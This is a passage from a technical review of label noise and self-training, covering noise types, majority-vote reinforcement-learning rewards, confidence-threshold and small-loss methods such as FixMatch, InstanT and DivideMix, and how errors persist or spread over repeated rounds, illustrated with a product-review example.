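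In another version, every point was equally likely to have a wrong label, and its position affected only which wrong label it got. The network's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy under class-dependent noise. The effect of the noise therefore depends mainly on whether the input affects the chance of an error. Benchmarks where the input affects only which wrong label is given, like the one by Ma and colleagues, may understate the harm from feature-dependent noise.

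Oyen and colleagues also worked out how much class-dependent noise a perfect learner can tolerate. Suppose a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong, spread evenly over s other classes. The correct label has a share of 1 − ε and each wrong one has ε/s, so they are equally common when

ε = s/(s + 1).

With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the other nine, this threshold is 90%. If all the errors in a class go to a single other class, it is 50%. The network's accuracy fell steeply near the predicted thresholds.

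### Smaller differences on photographs

The results were less clear on real images. Oyen and colleagues used a program that gives similar-looking pictures similar codes, and averaged the codes in each class. Pictures with codes close to their class average were the most likely to get a wrong label. The table compares this noise with class-dependent noise when wrong labels go to a single similar class. MixUp is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels.

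| Dataset | Wrong labels | Untreated, class-dependent | Untreated, feature-dependent | MixUp, class-dependent | MixUp, feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 35.3% | 35.9% | 12.3% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 64.8% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
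| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.6% | 27.1% |

For the untreated network, the pattern of errors hardly matters on CIFAR-10 but lowers accuracy by four or five percentage points on CIFAR-100. The gaps are larger when a wrong label can be any of five similar classes, at about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong.

Memorisation probably explains some of the small gaps. On CIFAR-10, the untreated network scores 78%, 59% and 35% when 80%, 60% and 40% of the labels are correct. A network that has memorised its training set tends to give a new image the label of the training images it most resembles, so its accuracy follows the share of correct labels, wherever the errors are. A method that resists memorisation depends more on which label is in the majority.

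When 60% of labels are wrong, MixUp's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on how the errors are distributed. Under class-dependent noise, every image has a 60% chance of carrying the same wrong label as others of its class, so most labels in every class are wrong and accuracy falls to 12%. Under feature-dependent noise with the same average rate, some images have a much lower chance of a wrong label, and accuracy is 42%. Once wrong labels outnumber correct ones on average, accuracy is higher if the errors are concentrated in some of the images.

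Two things probably explain why the photographs show less harm than the artificial points. The codes depend on visual similarity, which need not match the features a network uses to tell classes apart. The errors were also a matter of chance, so a typical picture of a dog could keep its correct label while a similar one lost it. The number of classes doesn't explain the results. In Oyen and colleagues' five-dimensional artificial data, the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew from 10 to 50, but it was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

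### Shrinkage and misdirection

Accuracy at the end of training reflects thousands of small steps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines these steps individually in language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions, each of which earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It adds up these changes over a batch of problems and applies the sum, called the update, to the whole model.

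The correct answers may not be available. In that case, one can treat the most common of the model's 16 answers as correct. This is a form of self-training without a confidence threshold, and the labels are wrong whenever the model's favourite answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues compare the resulting update, G_mv, with the "gold" update G_gold that the correct answers would have produced:

G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥.

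β measures *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that the wrong labels remove. E⊥ is *misdirection*, the change they add at right angles to it. If β is below 1, shrinkage only shortens the step, while misdirection makes the model learn something that isn't in the gold update.

In the product-review example, correct labels would at first push the word-counting model's weight for "cheap" 375 units towards "positive". Apart from chance variation, labeller A's errors only shrink this push, and the push on every other word's weight, by a fifth. Labeller B's errors reverse the push on "cheap". The 1,000 reviews that B mislabels differ in most of their words, but they all contain "cheap", so they all push its weight in the same direction.

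Wilson and colleagues call errors *coherent* if they push the model in a common direction. Take B vectors of typical size s, and let ρ be their average alignment, which is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if the vectors are identical. The squared length of their sum is

B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ].

The sum of B unrelated vectors grows only with the square root of B because the vectors largely cancel, whereas the sum of B vectors that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to B.

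The paper's Proposition 2 applies this formula to the errors and to the gold update. Let R be the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, and let ε be the share of problems with a wrong majority answer. Then

R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g],

where B is the number of problems in the batch. The typical size and average alignment are s_e and ρ_e for the misdirecting part of the errors, and s_g and ρ_g for the gold contributions of individual problems. If ρ_e is 0, misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If ρ_e is positive, R never falls below about ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

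For example, suppose 20% of the majority answers are wrong, ρ_g is 0.02, and errors and gold contributions have the same typical size. R then takes these values:

| Errors | 256 problems | 2,560 problems | Unlimited batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Coherent (ρ_e = 0.04) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Ten times as much data removes two thirds of the misdirection from unrelated errors and hardly any of the misdirection from coherent ones.

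### Random flips and flips by length

Wilson and colleagues tested this with solutions that a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had written for 636 problems. They altered the correct rewards in two ways. In one version, they flipped a given share at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, taking rewards away from the longest correct solutions and giving them to the shortest incorrect ones. On every problem, this rule favours short solutions more than the correct rewards do.

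Wilson and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between each altered update and the gold update, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates differ if they come from different problems, so they split the problems into halves, measured how similar each kind of update was across the halves, and corrected for this variation. The corrected cosine estimates how similar the altered and gold updates would be if computed from unlimited problems, and it can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

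| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The random column follows from algebra. If each reward flips with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_gold, with the same factor that Angluin and Laird found for classification. The experiment confirms that the update keeps its direction, but at 30% noise the expected update is only 40% as long as the gold update, so chance variation matters more. As a result, updates from the two halves of the problems agreed too little to support a confidence interval for the 30% figure.

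In the length column, just as many rewards were wrong, but the direction was mostly lost at 20% and partly reversed at 31%. Proposition 2 alone cannot explain the reversal, because misdirection can turn an update by at most a right angle. The negative cosine therefore means that β was above 1, so the rule had removed all of the gold update and begun to push in the opposite direction.

The error rate matters a great deal once errors are coherent. In the results of Wilson and colleagues, the alignment of the length-based errors stayed between 0.042 and 0.048 while the cosine fell from 0.77 to −0.13. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the coherence of errors, and not their rate, determines whether a model's own labels can replace correct ones. Coherent errors are also not always so harmful. The errors of a separately trained reward model, which scores solutions by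 predicting how much people will like them, had an alignment of 0.054, yet the corrected cosine was 0.98. The comparison is loose because this model gives continuous scores, but it suggests that the size and direction of coherent errors matter as well.

### When a model votes on its own answers

The length rule is artificial. For self-training, the important question is whether a model's own mistakes are coherent, and Wilson and colleagues found that they were not at the start of training. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the corrected cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates was 1 within the margin of error. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the gold contributions, about the same as for random rewards.

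The majority answer was right on only about a third of that model's training problems. A wrong majority does limited damage because the model learns mostly from the other problems in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the majority-vote update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of the 76 problems they examined where the majority answer was wrong.

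This comparison leaves out problems on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, because they contribute nothing to the gold update. Majority voting often still rewards some answers on problems the model never solves. When Wilson and colleagues included them, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update, although the corrected cosine stayed close to 1. With batches of practical size, the model's mistakes therefore add a lot of noise, even if it would average out over many more problems.

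Another test compared two sources of labels with almost the same accuracy. After 20 training steps, the current model's majority answer was right on 35% of problems, while the original, untrained model's was right on 33%. Labels from the current model produced 98% of the gold update, but labels from the original model produced only 63%. The two-point difference in accuracy is far too small to explain that gap.

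Errors that cancel within each step can still add up over many steps. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates and 0.001 for random rewards. The errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so a small part of the error was shared across steps.

The final results also differed when Wilson and colleagues tested the models on 500 mathematics problems, almost all absent from the training data. After 20 steps, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 24 percentage points, and training on correct answers raised it by 26. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote training, and to 84.5% with correct answers. Majority-vote training mostly made the model more likely to give the answer it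 already gave most often.

It did correct some majority answers. Among the 134 hardest test problems, the majority answer changed from wrong to right on 13 of 66 and from right to wrong on 3 of the other 68. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap with training on gold labels, which suggests that something other than chance variation within each step caused the gap.

The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single Qwen model. Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Other researchers have seen models trained on their own votes improve at first and then collapse. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when models share a misconception across many problems, or when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. Mathematics problems with specific numerical answers are a favourable case for majority voting because two wrong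 answers seldom have much in common.

### How far the experiments agree

Random errors were the least harmful kind in the linear-classifier tests, and in the reinforcement-learning tests they left the expected update in the right direction. Errors that followed a simple rule were much worse in both. The main exception is the tests on photographs, where the errors followed no strict rule and the untreated network probably memorised its labels. Overall, there is good evidence that the number of errors is a poor guide to the damage, but no fixed number of random errors does as much harm as one patterned error.

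The measurements are also hard to compare because a change in an update's direction may not change any prediction. Even labeller C's first errors are coherent and weaken the push on "cheap" towards "positive", but a model that sees only that word changes its predictions only when q passes 0.375. Wilson and colleagues' cosines can therefore change well before coherent errors become a majority, while accuracy may not change until then.

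The researchers introduced most of the errors in these experiments themselves. A rule that flips the label of every long prompt is more consistent than any human labeller, which probably exaggerates the harm. But real errors can be worse in other ways. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a benchmark for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, which includes real mistakes by experts, paid workers, automatic methods and language models. Those mistakes were considerably harder to overcome than simulated noise, and methods designed to resist label noise fell short of what was achievable.

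## Whether confidence separates right labels from wrong ones

Self-training relies on a model's mistakes having lower confidence than its correct predictions. But a model trained on noisy labels learns the probability of each observed label, P(Y' | x), so its confidence measures how predictable a label is, not how likely it is to be true. *InstanT* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that in self-training, once some pseudo-labels are wrong, the softmax outputs approximate the probabilities of the noisy labels. A confidence of 0.97 then means that about 97% of similar inputs have the predicted label, whether the labellers were nearly always right about them or nearly always made the same mistake.

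### An ideal learner and the three labellers

Suppose a learner has unlimited data from one of the three labellers. The learner can tell from a review's text whether the reviewer was pleased and whether the word "cheap" occurs. These two features divide the reviews into four groups. In each group, the learner predicts the most common label, and its confidence is that label's share of the group.

Under labeller A, 90% of the labels in every group are right, so confidence is 0.9 everywhere and all 10,000 predictions are correct. A threshold of 0.95 rejects all of them. Under labeller B, all labels within a group agree, so confidence is 1.0 everywhere. The same threshold keeps all 10,000 predictions, including the wrong ones for the 1,000 favourable "cheap" reviews.

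Labeller C's results depend on q, the share of favourable "cheap" reviews that C marks negative. Only this group differs from one row to the next:

| Labeller | Prediction for favourable "cheap" reviews | Confidence | Correct | Passes 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.90 | yes | no |
| C, q = 0.03 | positive | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| C, q = 0.6 | negative | 0.60 | no | no |
| C, q = 0.97 | negative | 0.97 | no | yes |
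| B | negative | 1.00 | no | yes |

If a share ρ of the labels in such a group is wrong, the learner's confidence is the larger of ρ and 1 − ρ. A threshold of 0.95 rejects the group when ρ is between 0.05 and 0.95 and keeps it otherwise. Thresholds therefore remove inconsistent errors and keep consistent ones. Confidence is 0.97 both when ρ = 0.03 and when ρ = 0.97, so no rule based only on confidence can accept the mostly correct group and reject the mostly wrong one.

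This learner is perfectly calibrated in every row when measured against the labels it was given. Against the true labels, its expected calibration error is 0.1 under both A and B. Its accuracy is 0.1 higher than its confidence under A and 0.1 lower under B.

Real networks deviate from this ideal. A network that memorised A's labels could be more than 95% confident about many of them, right and wrong. Memorisation is a training problem that more data or earlier stopping can reduce, but the ideal learner makes B's mistakes even with unlimited data and no memorisation.

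### A fixed threshold

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) designed FixMatch, the best-known method with a fixed threshold, for *semi-supervised learning*, where a few inputs have correct labels and the rest have none. The model first classifies a slightly shifted or mirrored version of an unlabelled image. If its highest class probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. The model is then trained to predict the pseudo-label from a heavily distorted version of the same image.

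With only 250 labelled images, FixMatch classified 94.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and with 40 it classified 88.6%. Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold and compared the pseudo-labels with the true labels at the end of training:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
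| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Higher thresholds give cleaner pseudo-labels, but a threshold of 0.95 rejected fewer than 2% of the images and kept wrong labels for another 3.4%. Even if every rejected prediction was wrong, nearly two thirds of the model's mistakes had a confidence of 0.95 or more. The model started with only correct labels, so these mistakes came from its own predictions. Training on a pseudo-label raises the model's confidence in it, whether or not it is correct, and by the end few predictions fell below the threshold.

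FixMatch also depends heavily on the labelled images. When Sohn and colleagues gave it one image per class, median accuracy was 78% if the images were typical of their classes. If the images were outliers, accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. The threshold did not prevent this failure, even though the outliers were correctly labelled. A starting set that included labeller B's mistakes would be a harder test.

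### Weights instead of a cut-off

A fixed threshold treats all pseudo-labels above it as equally reliable and ignores the others. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, showed what this can cost with points that form two interlocking crescents, only four of them labelled. FixMatch left out about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. Their own method, SoftMatch, multiplies the loss on each pseudo-label by a weight that depends on its confidence c:

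weight = exp(−(c − μ)² / 2σ²) if c < μ, and 1 otherwise.

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the model's confidence on unlabelled data. As the model becomes more confident, the confidence required of its labels also rises. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, SoftMatch reduced the test error from FixMatch's 46.4% to 37.1%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where FixMatch already worked well, the error fell only from 4.2% to 4.0%.

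SoftMatch would solve the ideal learner's problem with labeller A. Every confidence equals the mean, 0.9, so all the correct predictions get full weight. Under labeller B every confidence is 1.0, so the 1,000 wrong predictions get full weight too.

With labeller C, the affected tenth of the reviews has lower confidence than the rest. However small the gap, that tenth lies exactly three standard deviations below the mean, so its weight is about 1%. SoftMatch would therefore nearly eliminate both the errors at q = 0.97, which a fixed threshold keeps, and the correct predictions at q = 0.03. Neither effect is likely in practice, because real reviews are ambiguous for many reasons. This makes the standard deviation σ larger, and a gap of 0.03 would then hardly change the weight.

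*Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Zhu, Ke and Lau, 2023) derives the whole weighting curve from the data. After each pass through the data, the method fits a mixture of two bell-like curves to the confidence values and takes the one with the higher average to represent the correct pseudo-labels. It then weights each pseudo-label by the probability that it belongs to that curve. Adding this to FixMatch cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 13.8% to 7.5% with 40 labels, but made almost no difference with 250.

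In their experiments, correct pseudo-labels had higher confidence than wrong ones from early in training. Labeller B's errors could reverse that order, because a single common word is enough to predict them, whereas predicting the other labels requires working out the reviewer's opinion. Partway through training, a network might well be most confident when it labels a "cheap" review "negative", and the method would then give the wrong labels the most weight.

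### A separate threshold for each input

InstanT is the one method here that could in principle reject B's errors. It sets a higher threshold for inputs on which the model is more likely to be wrong. Let k be the predicted class and s the second most probable true class. Let T_ik(x) be the probability that an input x of true class i receives the pseudo-label k. The threshold is

τ(x) = T_kk(x) P(Y = s | x) + Σ_{i≠k} T_ik(x) P(Y = i | x).

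The noisy probability of k is T_kk(x) P(Y = k | x) plus the same sum over the other classes that appears in τ(x). It therefore exceeds τ(x) only if P(Y = k | x) is greater than P(Y = s | x), which makes k the most probable true class. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that a pseudo-label above its threshold is correct with a probability that approaches 1 as the model's estimates improve.

Under labeller B, the model always calls favourable "cheap" reviews negative. These reviews are certainly positive, so their threshold is 1, and InstanT rejects the predictions because no confidence can exceed 1. For unfavourable "cheap" reviews, the formula gives a threshold of 0. InstanT also applies a general minimum to all inputs, but a confidence of 1.0 passes it. InstanT would therefore separate the 1,000 wrong predictions from the 250 right ones, although the model is equally confident about all of them.

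This is possible because of the information in T(x), not the confidence. InstanT estimates T(x) by comparing the model's pseudo-labels with the correct labels of the labelled set. If those labels also came from B, they would match the pseudo-labels perfectly, so the estimated error rates would be zero, the threshold for favourable "cheap" reviews would fall to the general minimum, and InstanT would accept every mistake. Even a correctly labelled set has to contain enough favourable "cheap" reviews, and a random sample of 40 reviews would contain four on average.

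The measured gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. With 40 labels on STL-10, another image dataset, adding only the input-specific thresholds to FixMatch raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.9%, but each figure had an uncertainty of between four and six points. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the full InstanT method scored 53.9% and FixMatch 45.1%, but a rival without input-specific thresholds reached 52.0%. With 10,000 labels, InstanT beat FixMatch by less than a point.

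### Selection by small training loss

FixMatch and its successors start from correct labels and guard against the model's own errors. When the given labels are unreliable, a common approach is to trust those on which the model has a small loss. Cross-entropy loss is small when the model assigns the given label a high probability, whereas confidence does not depend on the given label.

For the ideal learner, the 1,000 favourable "cheap" reviews have these losses:

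| Labeller | Correct labels | Loss on each | Wrong labels | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.11 | 100 | 2.30 |
| C, q = 0.6 | 400 | 0.92 | 600 | 0.51 |
| C, q = 0.97 | 30 | 3.51 | 970 | 0.03 |
| B | 0 | – | 1,000 | 0 |

Under labeller A, small losses identify the correct labels perfectly, whereas a confidence threshold of 0.95 would reject every prediction. But once most labels in a group are wrong, the correct labels have the larger losses.

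*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks together. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The networks use all the data at first, but over ten passes the share they use falls to 1 − ε, where ε is the known or estimated noise rate. The method relies on networks learning the true pattern before they memorise wrong labels. The exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own selection mistakes, since two networks with different random starting weights should make different mistakes.

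On MNIST, with half of the labels wrong at random, Co-teaching scored 91.3% and standard training 66.1%. In a harder test, 45% of the labels in each class were switched to one other class, so the correct label was still the most common in every class, at 55%. Co-teaching scored 87.6% and standard training 56.5%. Han and colleagues note that if more than half of the labels were wrong in this way, no method could learn the classes without further assumptions.

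The artificial errors in the experiments did not depend on the image, so the results don't show how well Co-teaching works with labellers like C. The table gives some idea. At q = 0.6 the overall noise rate is 6%, so Co-teaching would discard the 600 labels with the largest losses, which would be all 400 correct labels for favourable "cheap" reviews and only 200 of the 600 wrong labels. The second network would not help, because "cheap" predicts the label equally well for both networks.

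Feature-dependent errors can also shorten the early period that the method depends on, as they did in the MNIST experiments with confusable digits.

### How DivideMix divides the data

DivideMix combines small-loss selection with self-training. Where Co-teaching discards suspect examples, DivideMix discards only their labels and keeps the inputs. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, give the following algorithm:

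1. Train two networks on all the labels for a short warm-up, which is 10 passes for CIFAR-10.
2. Compute one network's loss on every training example and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. For each example, let w be the probability that it belongs to the curve with the smaller average loss.
3. Treat examples with w of at least 0.5 as labelled and the others as unlabelled. Use this division to train the other network.
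4. Replace each remaining label y with the blend wy + (1 − w)p, where p is the network's average prediction over several distorted versions of the image. For the unlabelled examples, use the average prediction of both networks. Sharpen all these labels, which means moving their probabilities closer to 0 or 1.
5. Train on blended pairs of images and labels, as in MixUp. Then divide the data again and repeat.

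The value w measures how well a label fits the model's predictions, and the method treats it as the probability that the label is correct.

The table compares DivideMix with standard training. The CIFAR figures are the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and identifying that point requires correct labels.

| Dataset and errors | Standard training | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% of labels redrawn at random | 79.4% | 94.6% |
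| CIFAR-10, 80% redrawn at random | 62.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% changed to a similar class | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% redrawn at random | 46.7% | 74.6% |
| Clothing1M (errors from web text) | 69.2% | 74.8% |

Changing a label to a similar class, such as deer to horse, depends on the class but not on the picture. Only Clothing1M has feature-dependent errors. DivideMix gained 5.5 points on it and did slightly better than progressive label correction, but a quarter of its predictions were still wrong. On CIFAR-N, DivideMix's results differed little between human and artificial errors. Together, these results suggest that loss-based selection can handle many real feature-dependent errors.

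Li, Socher and Hoi also had a weaker version of labeller B's problem. When the noise changed labels to a similar class, the network learned the errors during the warm-up and became overconfident. Most losses were close to zero, so the mixture could not separate right labels from wrong ones. They solved this by penalising confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out again.

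The same penalty would not expose B's errors. It would lower the ideal learner's confidence from 1.0 to about 0.78 on every prediction, right or wrong, so all the losses would still be equal. The penalty works when the network has learned the errors less firmly than the correct labels.

Under labeller C at q = 0.97, DivideMix could make the labels worse. The 30 correct labels each have a loss of 3.51, while the 970 wrong ones have losses close to zero. The mixture would most likely flag the 30 as wrong, and the networks would relabel them "negative". Wrong divisions can also do damage before they can be corrected, so *SemiNLL* (2020) proposes dividing each small batch separately instead of dividing the whole dataset once per pass.

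### Keeping only the most confident weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, the relevant confidence is the supervisor's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tried training the student on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class about which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were correct. The results were similar on language tasks and chess puzzles.

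Miscalibration doesn't explain this, because the researchers found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated. The supervisors had learned from correct labels, so their confidence indicated how often they were right. The filter surely removed many wrong labels, but it also removed at least 80% of the data, and the students could already overcome some of the supervisors' errors without filtering. Cleaner labels can make up for the lost data when 40% of the labels are wrong, but apparently not when 20% are.

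Confident labels may also be unrepresentative, because they tend to belong to easy examples. In a related experiment, models trained only on correct labels for easy chess puzzles did well on average, but on hard puzzles they were no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, including harder examples generally raised accuracy when all labels were correct and the amount of data was held constant. Filtering by confidence can therefore improve the labels but remove the hard examples the student most needs.

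### Better calibration and uncertainty estimates

Confidence thresholds may fail because the confidence estimates are poor, in which case better estimates would fix the problem. Sohn and colleagues suggest combining FixMatch with improved calibration and uncertainty estimation. This is reasonable for the mistakes FixMatch makes, since a network trained on its own pseudo-labels becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies, but the same reasoning does not apply to Labeller B's errors.

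Calibrating the ideal learner to B's labels changes nothing, because its confidence already matches them perfectly. Suppose we calibrate it to trusted labels instead. Every prediction has a confidence of 1.0, and 90% are correct, so a method that adjusts confidence without looking at the input can only lower every confidence to 0.9. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the truth but still wrong about the same 1,000 reviews. Any confidence threshold will either keep all its predictions or reject them all.

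Checking calibration separately on the reviews containing "cheap" would reveal the problem, since only 250 of those 1,250 predictions are correct. But someone would have to think of checking that word, or have enough trusted labels to see the pattern.

Besides using the softmax, one can estimate uncertainty by training several networks and seeing where they disagree, or by measuring how far an input is from the training data. Both methods detect a lack of evidence, so they might well flag B's errors if only a handful of reviews contained "cheap". But with 1,250 such reviews, all marked negative, the networks would agree, and a new "cheap" review would be close to the training data.

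A better test is to change the input. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" changes the ideal learner's prediction for the 1,000 favourable reviews but not for the 250 unfavourable ones. This separates B's errors perfectly, but only because whoever chose the replacement knew which word to replace. General rephrasing is less targeted. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports an experiment in which strong students rephrased the inputs and were rewarded for giving the same answer to both versions. This brought no improvement on the language tasks tried.

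## What repeated rounds of self-training do

Over several rounds of self-training, wrong labels can *persist* because each new model reproduces them. A round can also *complete* a partial error. If 60% of the labels in a group are wrong and the model gives the whole group the majority label, every label in the group becomes wrong. Errors can also *spread* to inputs that the original labeller would have labelled correctly. These effects have different causes, so a method that prevents one may not prevent the others.

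### Persistence and completion

The ideal learner from the previous section can tell whether a reviewer was pleased and whether a review contains "cheap". Suppose that in each round it learns how common each label is in each of the four groups, then gives every review the likelier label for its group. There is no confidence threshold, and the next learner sees only the new labels. The number of wrong labels among the 10,000 reviews then changes as follows:

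| Labeller | Original labels | After one round | After every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, q = 0.4 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| C, q = 0.6 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All the change happens in the first round. Afterwards the labels within each group agree, so the next learner is fully confident and reproduces them exactly. At q = 0.6, rounding to the more likely label turns labeller C's labels into labeller B's in one round. At q = 0.4, the same rounding removes all of C's errors. The resulting learners are equally confident in both cases. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have prevented the damage at q = 0.6, but also the correction at q = 0.4.

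The outcome depends on the learner as well as the labels. A model whose only input is whether a review contains "cheap" cannot distinguish pleased customers from the others. At q = 0.4, 650 of the 1,250 "cheap" reviews are labeled "negative", so this model classifies them all as negative. Every pleased customer's "cheap" review then has the wrong label, including those that were labeled correctly before, whereas the ideal learner would have corrected the wrong labels.

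### Rounded and sampled labels

Instead of rounding, self-training can draw each new label at random from the model's probabilities. At q = 0.6, the ideal learner gives each favourable "cheap" review a 60% chance of the label "negative", so the expected number of errors among the 1,000 reviews stays at 600 in every round. It also stays at 400 for q = 0.4 and at 1,000 for labeller A. On average, sampling therefore doesn't add or remove errors as rounding does.

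The actual number of errors still changes randomly from round to round. Starting from 600, it will typically have moved by about 50 after ten rounds and about 150 after a hundred. If the process ran long enough, usually for more than a thousand rounds, all 1,000 labels would end up the same, and they would be wrong with probability 0.6.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give a general form of this argument. Let p(y) be the model's probability for label y. Training on labels drawn from p changes the model's parameters, on average, in the direction

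Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the favourable "cheap" reviews, each label "negative" raises the score for "negative" by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and each label "positive" lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.6. Since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6, the two cancel. Rounded labels only ever push the score up.

Many methods lie between these extremes. DivideMix, for instance, sharpens its labels instead of rounding them. If a method squares the odds between two labels in every round, a 60% share of wrong labels grows to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% in four rounds, while a 40% share shrinks to 0.2%. Repeated sharpening approaches the same labels as rounding, but more slowly, so other examples have time to change the model's predictions for a group.

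### How errors spread

In the example, completion can make at most 1,000 labels wrong, because only 1,000 reviews are favourable and contain "cheap". Errors can spread further only if the learner relies on something that mislabelled reviews share with other reviews.

Suppose "budget" often appears near "cheap", as in "cheap enough for a student budget", and never appears without it in the 10,000 labelled reviews. Labeller B has marked all 1,250 "cheap" reviews negative, and 500 of them also contain "budget". In the first training step, the word-counting model moves the weight of "cheap" by 625 units towards "negative" and the weight of "budget" by 250. Nothing in the data shows that "budget" did not influence B's decisions, and a penalty on large weights will keep some of the negative weight on it.

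Now the model labels a pool of new reviews. The pool includes 2,000 that contain "budget" but not "cheap", and 1,600 of these are favourable. B would have labelled all of them correctly. If the model labels half of the favourable ones negative, 800 new errors enter the training set, and the next model learns from them that "budget" is a bad sign even without "cheap". In the round after that, the model may learn the same about "student".

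This requires a learner that relies on the words around "cheap" and not on the reviewer's opinion. The ideal learner would label all 2,000 reviews correctly, so it would repeat B's errors forever without spreading them. The labelled set must also contain few reviews with "budget" alone, because enough of these with correct labels would show the learner that only "cheap" matters. Errors spread between reviews through the same kind of similarity that links neighbours in the theorem by Wei and colleagues. In the theorem, correct labels outnumber the wrong ones nearby and override them, but here almost all the nearest labelled reviews have wrong labels.

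Computational linguists ran into this problem, which they called *semantic drift*, in the 1990s and 2000s, when they built word lists by *bootstrapping*. This method starts from a few examples, finds phrases that occur around them, and uses those phrases to collect more words. A list of cities might begin with "Paris" and "London" and lead to the phrase "flights to", which also brings in "Spain". Phrases that go with countries then bring in more countries, until the list is no longer about cities.

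### Confirmation bias with correct starting labels

Self-training can go wrong even if every original label is correct, because the first model makes its own mistakes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured how much harm this does. They gave an image network the correct labels for a few hundred or a few thousand pictures and let it label the rest. After each pass through the data, the network's latest probabilities became the new pseudo-labels. One extra loss term sharpened the labels over time by pushing each prediction towards a single class, and another kept the network from putting every picture in the same class.

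As training went on, the network became far more certain of its wrong predictions. Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies. One was MixUp, which makes a network less confident. The other was to include at least 16 correctly labelled pictures in every batch of 100. With 500 labelled pictures, a batch would otherwise contain about one, and the pseudo-labels would dominate the training. The table shows the resulting error rates on pictures held out from training:

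| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With 16 labelled pictures per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With MixUp | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

A network trained on 500 labelled pictures alone had a test error of 43.6%, so self-training without the remedies seems to have increased the error. With 4,000 labels, training on the labelled pictures alone gave an error of 19.3%, and self-training cut it substantially. The comparison is loose because the test pictures and some settings differed, but it fits the idea that self-training amplifies both good and bad first predictions.

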